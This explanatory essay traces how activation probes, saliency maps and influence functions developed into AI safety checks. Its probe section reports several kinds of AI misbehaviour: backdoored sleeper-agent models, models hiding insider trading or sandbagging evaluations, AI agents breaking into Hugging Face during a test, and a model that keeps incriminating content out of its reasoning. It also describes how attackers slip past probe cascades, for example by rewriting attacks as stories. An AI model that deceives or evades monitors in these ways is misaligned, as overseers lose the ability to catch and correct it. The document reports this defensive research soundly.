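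Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents needed hardly any labelled examples. In the simplest version, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the model's activations after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. This gave them a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

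The researchers were surprised enough to run controls. Probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of a thousand random directions scored 95.3%. The method found nothing in the same model without a backdoor. At some layers, the activations for coding questions varied most by whether the prompt would set off the backdoor, so almost any reasonable method would have found the difference. These controls strengthen Anthropic's doubt that the result carries over to natural deception.

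In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran a more realistic test. They trained probes on simple honest and dishonest responses from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers concluded that this was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

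If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so a reviewer would read roughly a hundred false alarms for every real case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that a high AUROC does not make a valid alarm, and cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions lowered the success rate. It also warns that monitors can become outdated when a developer updates the model, which it lists as a separate problem.

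### The cost of checking every conversation

Detecting harmful requests from users was an easier first use for probes than detecting deception, because anyone can write examples of forbidden requests or have a language model write thousands of them. Companies also wanted a cheaper alternative to the first Constitutional Classifiers, which added almost a quarter to the cost of running Claude.

A probe takes little compute because it only has to multiply and add activations that the model has already computed to answer the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, where a probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate checking model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

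In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well cheap probes could detect harmful prompts. They trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that people had written while attacking other Claude models. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the model it guards. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because averaging could obscure the dangerous part of a long prompt.

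Cunningham and colleagues also tried probes as a first stage, with a large model checking only the prompts that the probe found suspicious. The cost of such a cascade is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. This reduced the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. Nobody had attacked the probes themselves, however, and Cunningham and colleagues warned that a cascade gives attackers a new opening: if they can fool the weak first stage, the strong second stage never sees the prompt.

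*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, recommended asking the model a question about the text and then probing its activations, provided the developer can spare the extra computation. A company that wants a check that adds almost no computation usually cannot use this method.

### The second Constitutional Classifiers

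Anthropic's next system also had to monitor Claude's answers as Claude wrote them, which made training harder. The probe had to score every token, but each training conversation had only one label, harmful or harmless. If two conversations had the same innocent opening and only one turned to nerve gas, ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5, because one of the two is labelled harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a training loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.

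In the finished system, a linear probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also examines the exchange, and the final score weights the two nearly equally. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first published classifiers, the usual comparison, refused 0.38%, but a later version of the old design had already lowered that to 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before this system. More impressively, the system needed about 40 times less computation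 than having a Haiku-sized model check everything.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four. If the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none by chance about one time in nine at that rate. The new system is probably at least as hard to break as the old one, but these numbers are not enough to establish that it is harder.

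### Probes on a million tokens

Google DeepMind's system looked for requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests can be hard to identify because a request to attack a server can look very much like a request to defend one. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so they also tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with harmful requests placed before, after or among collections of computer code.

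The standard probes missed most of the long attacks. A linear probe that averaged token scores over the prompt missed 99% of them, because averaging dilutes a short harmful request. If 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token in a million-token prompt scores −1, the average is −0.9999, while a completely harmless prompt averages −1. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%, because even small weights on harmless tokens add up when there are a million of them.

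The team's first remedy, MultiMax, does not average at all:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has processed them, and each vₕ is a pattern the probe has learned to detect. The probe takes each pattern's highest score anywhere in the prompt and adds these scores together. Twenty harmful tokens now count for as much in a long prompt as in a short one. But a harmless prompt with a million tokens also has many more chances to produce a stray high score, so false alarms rose.

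Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further tests. The probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. An automated search by an AI system produced designs that did about as well. The table compares the main designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a checker.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall weighted error |
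|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, with an overall error of 2.38%, but the training took 22 times as much compute.

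The last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the company wants to avoid interrupting honest users. With an earlier choice of weights, which made missed attacks count for even less, the selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.88% to 1.32%. Kramár and colleagues dropped those weights because the resulting classifiers missed too many attacks. Whether the probe or the language model is more accurate therefore depends on how heavily the company weighs each kind of error. The probe's cost is more than 10,000 times lower under either weighting.

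### What the cascade costs

The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. At that rate, a million such requests would lead to 7,000 interruptions for users, too many for a widely used product. The solution was again a cascade, this time with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold are treated as harmless, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between.

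Suppose that a check by the language model costs a tenth of a cent and a check by the probe costs one ten-thousandth of that. For a million requests the bill is as follows:

| Method | Language-model checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checks everything | 1,000,000 | $1,000.00 |
| Probe checks everything | 0 | $0.10 |
| Cascade, 8% passed on | 80,000 | $80.10 |
| Cascade, 3% passed on | 30,000 | $30.10 |

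The probe adds only ten cents, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many uncertain cases it passes to the language model. Kramár and colleagues put that share at 8% in their main results and about 3% in an appendix that discusses the same setting, so the cascade there costs somewhere between a twelfth and a thirtieth as much as the language model alone. They also report that a cascade can make fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean passing on only 2% of cases. The margins of error on these comparisons are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade is about as accurate as the language model, and far cheaper, than that it is more accurate.

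These results informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements list another fifteen people who worked on adding probes to the production system, which gives some idea of how the work was split between research and engineering.

Neither the new designs nor the cascade did much against attackers who adapt, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a story, and counted a rewritten attack only if it still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A cascade cannot make up the whole difference, because a story that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the language model.

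### Other developers in 2026

OpenAI followed within months. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 described "newly added activation classifiers" on two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, although OpenAI acknowledged that they also got in the way of harmless users. It did not say how much of the change was due to the activation classifiers.

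OpenAI then began using probes to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself as well. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, a few weeks after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to a series of more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The whole system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Since probes need almost no computation, nearly all of that must go to the investigators.

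There was good reason to look at activations as well as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, using a system that it said parallels its internal one.

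Smaller developers have begun to build probes too. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe built at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained specifically for this cyber-misuse policy, while Kimi K3 was given only a prompt. On short, isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

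Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that both succeeded and escaped notice fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Where the years went

Probes already worked on language models by 2018, but the first safety test came much later, mostly because there was little practical use for them. A company had little need to detect requests for dangerous help until it had a model that could give such help to millions of people, and chatbots of that kind arrived only at the end of 2022. Even then, the obvious way to check a conversation was to have another language model read it. Anthropic published figures for how much computation that took in January 2025. It published a study of monitors that needed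 less computation later that year, and by December a probe was scoring real traffic to Claude.

On this reading, about eight of the nine years passed before probes had a use, and engineering took about one. The split is approximate, because some of what probes needed was developed in those eight years, including language models good enough to write the training examples. Research on control tasks also taught people to distrust a high probe score.

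The engineering isn't finished either. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations were built for offline research and do not run inside the software that serves a model to its users. That software processes many users' requests together in one batch, so a monitor has to match activations to users, and the operator has to decide what to do with an answer if the probe's result is late. Khatri's company offers an open-source library for this and has an interest in describing the gap as large, but Alfano and colleagues had to solve similar problems. Their probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% under heavy load when it shared the model's processors, and by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor of its own.

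Two of the milestone dates could be moved. Readers who want a controlled test against other classifiers can use Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute monitors instead of the sleeper-agent test. Routine use began a little before OpenAI's detailed account of October 2026, because the company already required the monitoring in August.

| Milestone | Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | October 2016 | Alain and Bengio introduce probes | – |
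| Working method | October 2016 | The same paper applies them to two popular image classifiers | None |
| Useful in a controlled test | 2024 | Anthropic's probes detect prompts that trigger sleeper agents | About 8 years |
| Used on a real system | January 2026 | Google DeepMind announces probes in Gemini | 9 years 3 months |
| Routine use | August 2026 | OpenAI requires activation classifiers whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation | 9 years 10 months |

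## Did saliency maps become a dependable safety check?

Saliency maps had an obvious safety use from the start. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them, that can work in tests and then fail in use. A map that shows which part of a picture a classifier relies on should let a developer notice the shortcut before release.

### Plain and integrated gradients

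Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear classifier, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a given picture I₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the network's score for one kind of object, I is the picture, b is a constant and w is the gradient of the score. The map shows the size of w at each pixel, ignoring its sign. A single backward pass produces the whole map, so maps took little computation even in 2013. The bright pixels tended to lie on the object, and the team used them to enter a competition for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4% and the winner's was 29.9%, but their network was trained only on labels, without any marked object positions.

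A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, which can mislead. Suppose a network's score for pneumonia is

F(a, b) = 0.8 × min(a, 1) + 0.1 × b

where a is the size of a shadow on the lung and b is the brightness of a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray. The shadow raises the score until a reaches 1, and beyond that it makes no difference. An X-ray with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 0.9. At that point the gradient is 0 for the shadow and 0.1 for the label, so a developer who trusted the map would think that the network reads the label and ignores the lung.

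Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input x′, such as a black picture, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is the feature in question, and α goes from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real input. In the example, the shadow's gradient is 0.8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is 2, gives 0.8.

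| Feature | Blank input | Real input | Plain gradient | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung (a) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hospital label (b) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.9, exactly the difference between the scores of the real and blank inputs. Researchers call this completeness. For most networks, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well.

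### What the maps found

The first practical success was in research. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus turned the activations of a leading image classifier back into pictures and saw that its first two layers were missing some patterns and distorting others. They narrowed the first layer's filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them across the image in smaller steps. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

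They also tried a method that needs no gradients, now known as occlusion. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the prediction to "tennis ball".

Maps also exposed faults that accuracy scores had missed. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a mistake in the network's design. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers built on the same 9,963 photographs. The maps came from a related method that passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For one classifier, the maps of horse pictures highlighted the lower left corner, where about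 a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag was of an older type, although the story is often told about neural networks. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected it. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make pictures square. In another test, maps of a network playing a pinball video game showed that it didn't use the flippers. It scored endlessly by nudging the table, which a real pinball machine would have penalised.

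Shortcuts in medical models are more serious. During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 had come from different sources, so a network could use these details to tell them apart. Testing on X-rays from another hospital was enough to reveal the problem, and the maps helped explain it.

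### Do the maps depend on the model?

These are selected successes, and they don't show how often a map misleads. Measuring that is hard because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. If a map highlights the background, either the map or the model may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could distinguish the two cases, so they based the argument for their method on mathematical properties it should have.

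Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for one clear failure. A map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training pictures and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

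Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

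The positive and negative values in the integrated gradients map became scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, but a person could still make out the bird in the test picture. The formula multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the picture remains visible whatever the network has learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on specially built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which used a different threshold for how much a map had to change. So a method that fails the check on one dataset may pass on another, and passing shows only that the map depends on the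 model, which is much less than a doctor or an auditor needs.

### Comparisons on X-rays

Arun and colleagues also asked whether maps highlight the diseased part of an X-ray. They tested eight methods on two public collections, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia, in which experts had marked the abnormal areas. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering more of the marked area and less of the rest of the image.

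| What produced the highlighted area | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask shows where abnormalities usually appear and is the same for every patient. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, did significantly better than the mask, but it failed the randomisation test on both collections.

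In the Harvard-led *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared Grad-CAM and six other methods with radiologists. All seven methods were worse than the radiologists at locating ten common conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It did better when the model was more confident, so it helped least in the uncertain cases where a doctor would most want an explanation.

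A map can score poorly in these comparisons and still be right about the model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital label, an accurate map will highlight the label and score poorly. The comparisons do show that doctors shouldn't use maps to locate disease, although clinical researchers were using them that way. A network trained to locate abnormalities is better at this.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

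A safety check has to reveal problems that its users don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting flaws in models. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as flawed only if adding the planted signal to other pictures made it give the answer linked to that signal more than 85% of the time.

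When the researchers knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it, the maps did highlight it. The flawed network's gradient maps scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps from a sound network, which did not use the tag, scored 0.56. For dog breeds, the sound network's maps scored higher than the flawed network's (0.76 against 0.71). A map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

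On X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of the flawed and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37. A developer could not have learned much from this difference, because maps also vary widely between sound networks. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice on the collapsed-lung X-rays, some methods produced maps with a similarity below 0.2.

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw either results from TCAV, which tests whether a model uses a named concept such as stripes, or the training pictures that had most influenced the classifier's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

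| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw the maps rated the flawed model slightly lower, but a score of 3 is the middle of the scale, well short of rejection. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method led participants to reject the model unless they had been warned, and even then only TCAV did.

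### Can people predict the model?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a broader test of understanding. Its 1,150 participants saw pictures with a model's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted the model's answers on new pictures without maps. There were three tasks. The first model told huskies from wolves by the backgrounds of the pictures, the second told apart two families of leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last of three rounds.

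| Map shown during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

The best evidence that maps can help comes from a study by Colin and colleagues. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky model's output more than four times in five. Plain gradients gave no significant benefit on that task over all three rounds, but were among the best methods for leaves. No method gave a significant benefit for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts. If the ears of both foxes are highlighted, the user still doesn't know what about the ears matters.

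They also compared these results with a standard automatic test, which deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score drops. Methods that did well on that test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, so years of improving maps by that measure may not have helped their users.

### What the theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some maps are not guaranteed to show how the score changes when a feature changes. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The theorem applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a popular method that divides the score among the features by averaging over different ways of adding them.

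The pneumonia example shows why. If only the shadow varies, from its blank value of 0 to its real value of 2, three possible models could respond differently. In the first, the score rises to 0.8 by the time the shadow's value reaches 1, then stays level. In the second, it rises steadily to 0.8 over the whole range. In the third, it rises to 1.0 when the shadow's value reaches 1, then falls to 0.8. Completeness requires the shadow's attribution to be 0.8 in all three, because each score starts at 0 and ends at 0.8. But a slightly larger shadow would leave the first score unchanged, raise the second and lower the third.

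The general result is an inequality:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user might use a rule based only on the attributions to decide whether a model has some behaviour near a given input. The rule's sensitivity is the share of models with the behaviour that it is guaranteed to identify, and its specificity is the share of models without the behaviour that it is guaranteed to rule out. Under the theorem, no such rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than a coin toss, which achieves 50% on both.

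The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function made of straight pieces, which is true of reasonably large networks. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are completely reliable for small enough changes to the input. It also concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did well on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

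They recommend changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of models that respond to a 5% change in any of ten features, with no false alarms, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. This takes far more computation than a saliency map, but it tests the model's response directly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a separate, computer-checked proof about correlated features. If two features carry much the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that puts every pair of features in order and is faithful to each model must then change between models, so it can't be stable. A hospital that retrains its model could therefore see the "most important" feature change even though accuracy stays the same.

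### Why the maps spread anyway

Saporta and colleagues noted that by 2022 developers often presented heat maps to clinicians as an aid to diagnosis. Some commercial X-ray programs, such as Lunit INSIGHT CXR, display them on the scan. A trial can show that such a program finds disease without showing that its heat map helps clinicians. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who saw a model's prediction and a map did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

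Saliency maps are easy to add to a finished network, and doctors and regulators want explanations. The maps also look convincing. A map that outlines the lungs seems reasonable to a doctor even if an edge detector would have produced the same outline. Eye specialists in one study rated guided backpropagation highly, although it had failed the original sanity checks. Bad maps can stay in use for a long time because users rarely find out that a plausible explanation was wrong. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes the Harvard-led team's judgement that maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

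### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps reply that a map can suggest what to investigate even if it proves nothing. The successes support them, since researchers got an idea from a map and then confirmed it with a separate check. Lapuschkin's team saw a highlighted corner and then moved the tag, and Sundararajan's team saw identical scores and then examined the network's design. If the checks are quick, even a map that is often wrong can be useful.

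Combining many maps can make them more useful. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped their maps by similarity, so a person could look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of pictures. The grouping revealed the aeroplane padding, which people had missed when they looked through maps for all twenty kinds of object. Averaging over separately trained models can also deal with the instability described in *The Attribution Impossibility*, if the developer is willing to report two correlated features as tied.

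In language models, researchers have moved from the input to the model's internal steps. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method replaces part of the model with a substitute whose units tend to stand for recognisable concepts, and calculates how much each unit contributes to the next:

contribution = activation of the first unit × strength of its connection to the second

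This is close to multiplying a gradient by an input, but applied to every step instead of only the first. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph showed units for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas activations with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Most image maps were never tested this way. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model may work differently from the original.

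Saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, but that is not enough for a safety check. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in them still can't conclude that the model is sound, because the maps may not reveal a flaw that nobody thought to look for.

### The five dates

Saliency maps reached hospitals without first passing a convincing test. The husky experiment of 2021 came closest, but it compared maps mainly against having no explanation, and occlusion, which needs no gradients, also helped. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps could reveal unsuspected flaws, and the maps failed. Saliency maps have therefore not yet been shown to be a dependable safety check. Researchers applied attribution graphs to a public model after 11 years and 3 months, but they did so to study how the model worked, not to decide whether it was safe.

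| Milestone | Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | December 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues publish gradient maps for deep networks | – |
| Working method | December 2013 | The same paper produces each map with one backward pass | None |
| Useful in a controlled test | Not clearly reached | Maps help people predict one biased classifier in 2021, but fail to reveal unsuspected flaws in 2022 | At least 13 years |
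| Used on a real system | By October 2022 | Developers often show heat maps to clinicians | At most 8 years 10 months |
| Routine use | Not reached as a safety check | Heat maps are common, but mainly as an aid to diagnosis | At least 13 years |

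## Can influence functions find harmful training data?

A saliency map traces a model's answer to parts of the input, while an influence function traces it to the examples the model was trained on. Researchers call tracing an answer to training examples "training data attribution". If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer could in principle use this method to find the examples responsible, delete them and train the model again.

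Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. The mathematics comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad measurements can distort a result. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1974 paper by the statistician Frank Hampel. Cook and Weisberg (1980) used a dataset of 24 observations and a model with ten parameters, small enough to compute everything exactly.

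### The formula, tried on four deliveries

Koh and Liang used this formula for the effect of giving a training example z slightly more weight:

change in test error = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the error on the training example z, and it shows the direction in which that example pushes the model's weights. ∇L(z_test) is the same gradient for the case the developer wants to explain. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training error, and it describes how sharply that error curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into how far the weights move. Where the error curves sharply, one example can't move the weights far because the other examples hold them in place. The effect of removing one of n examples is the result multiplied by −1/n.

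Suppose a delivery firm predicts journey times with a single number, θ minutes per kilometre. It has four past deliveries, of 1, 1, 2 and 2 km, which took 2, 2, 3 and 5 minutes. If the error for each delivery is half the squared difference between predicted and actual time, θ = 2 gives the lowest total error. The firm suspects that the 5-minute delivery is making the model's predictions worse.

The model predicts 4 minutes for that delivery, 1 minute too few. The gradient is −2, the distance times the shortfall, and is negative because raising θ would reduce the error. H is the average squared distance, 2.5. More weight on this delivery would therefore raise θ at a rate of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and removing it should change θ by −0.8 / 4 = −0.2. For a new delivery of 1 km that took 1 minute, the test gradient is 1, so its error should also change by −0.2.

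| | Estimate | Actual removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Change in minutes per kilometre | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Change in error on the new delivery | −0.20 | −0.28 |

The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because one delivery out of four is a large share of the data. With 400 deliveries in the same proportions, the estimated change in θ would be within half a per cent of the true change.

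Koh and Liang avoided building H at all. To find H⁻¹v for some list of numbers v, their method starts with v and repeatedly computes

new estimate = v + (1 − H) × old estimate

With H = 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 1 / 0.5 = 2. Each step only requires multiplying H by a list of numbers, which takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" checked its estimates by removing training images and retraining. For a network with 2,616 parameters that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing images was 0.86. Another test used a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, trained after most of the young children had been removed from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model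 made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, those four were the most influential of the 20,000 patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

The hospital model was a logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions. Koh and Liang also used logistic regression for a spam filter, and deliberately mislabelled a tenth of its training emails. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest error.

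### A different question from the one intended

The formula assumes that the training error is shaped like a single bowl and that training stopped at the bottom. A large network has many low points, training usually ends before it reaches one, and in some directions the error is flat or curves downward. In a nearly flat direction, the formula divides by a curvature close to zero. A push of 1 divided by a curvature of 0.001 gives a movement of 1,000, far outside the region where the approximation is accurate. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to the curvature. With damping of 0.1, the movement is about 10.

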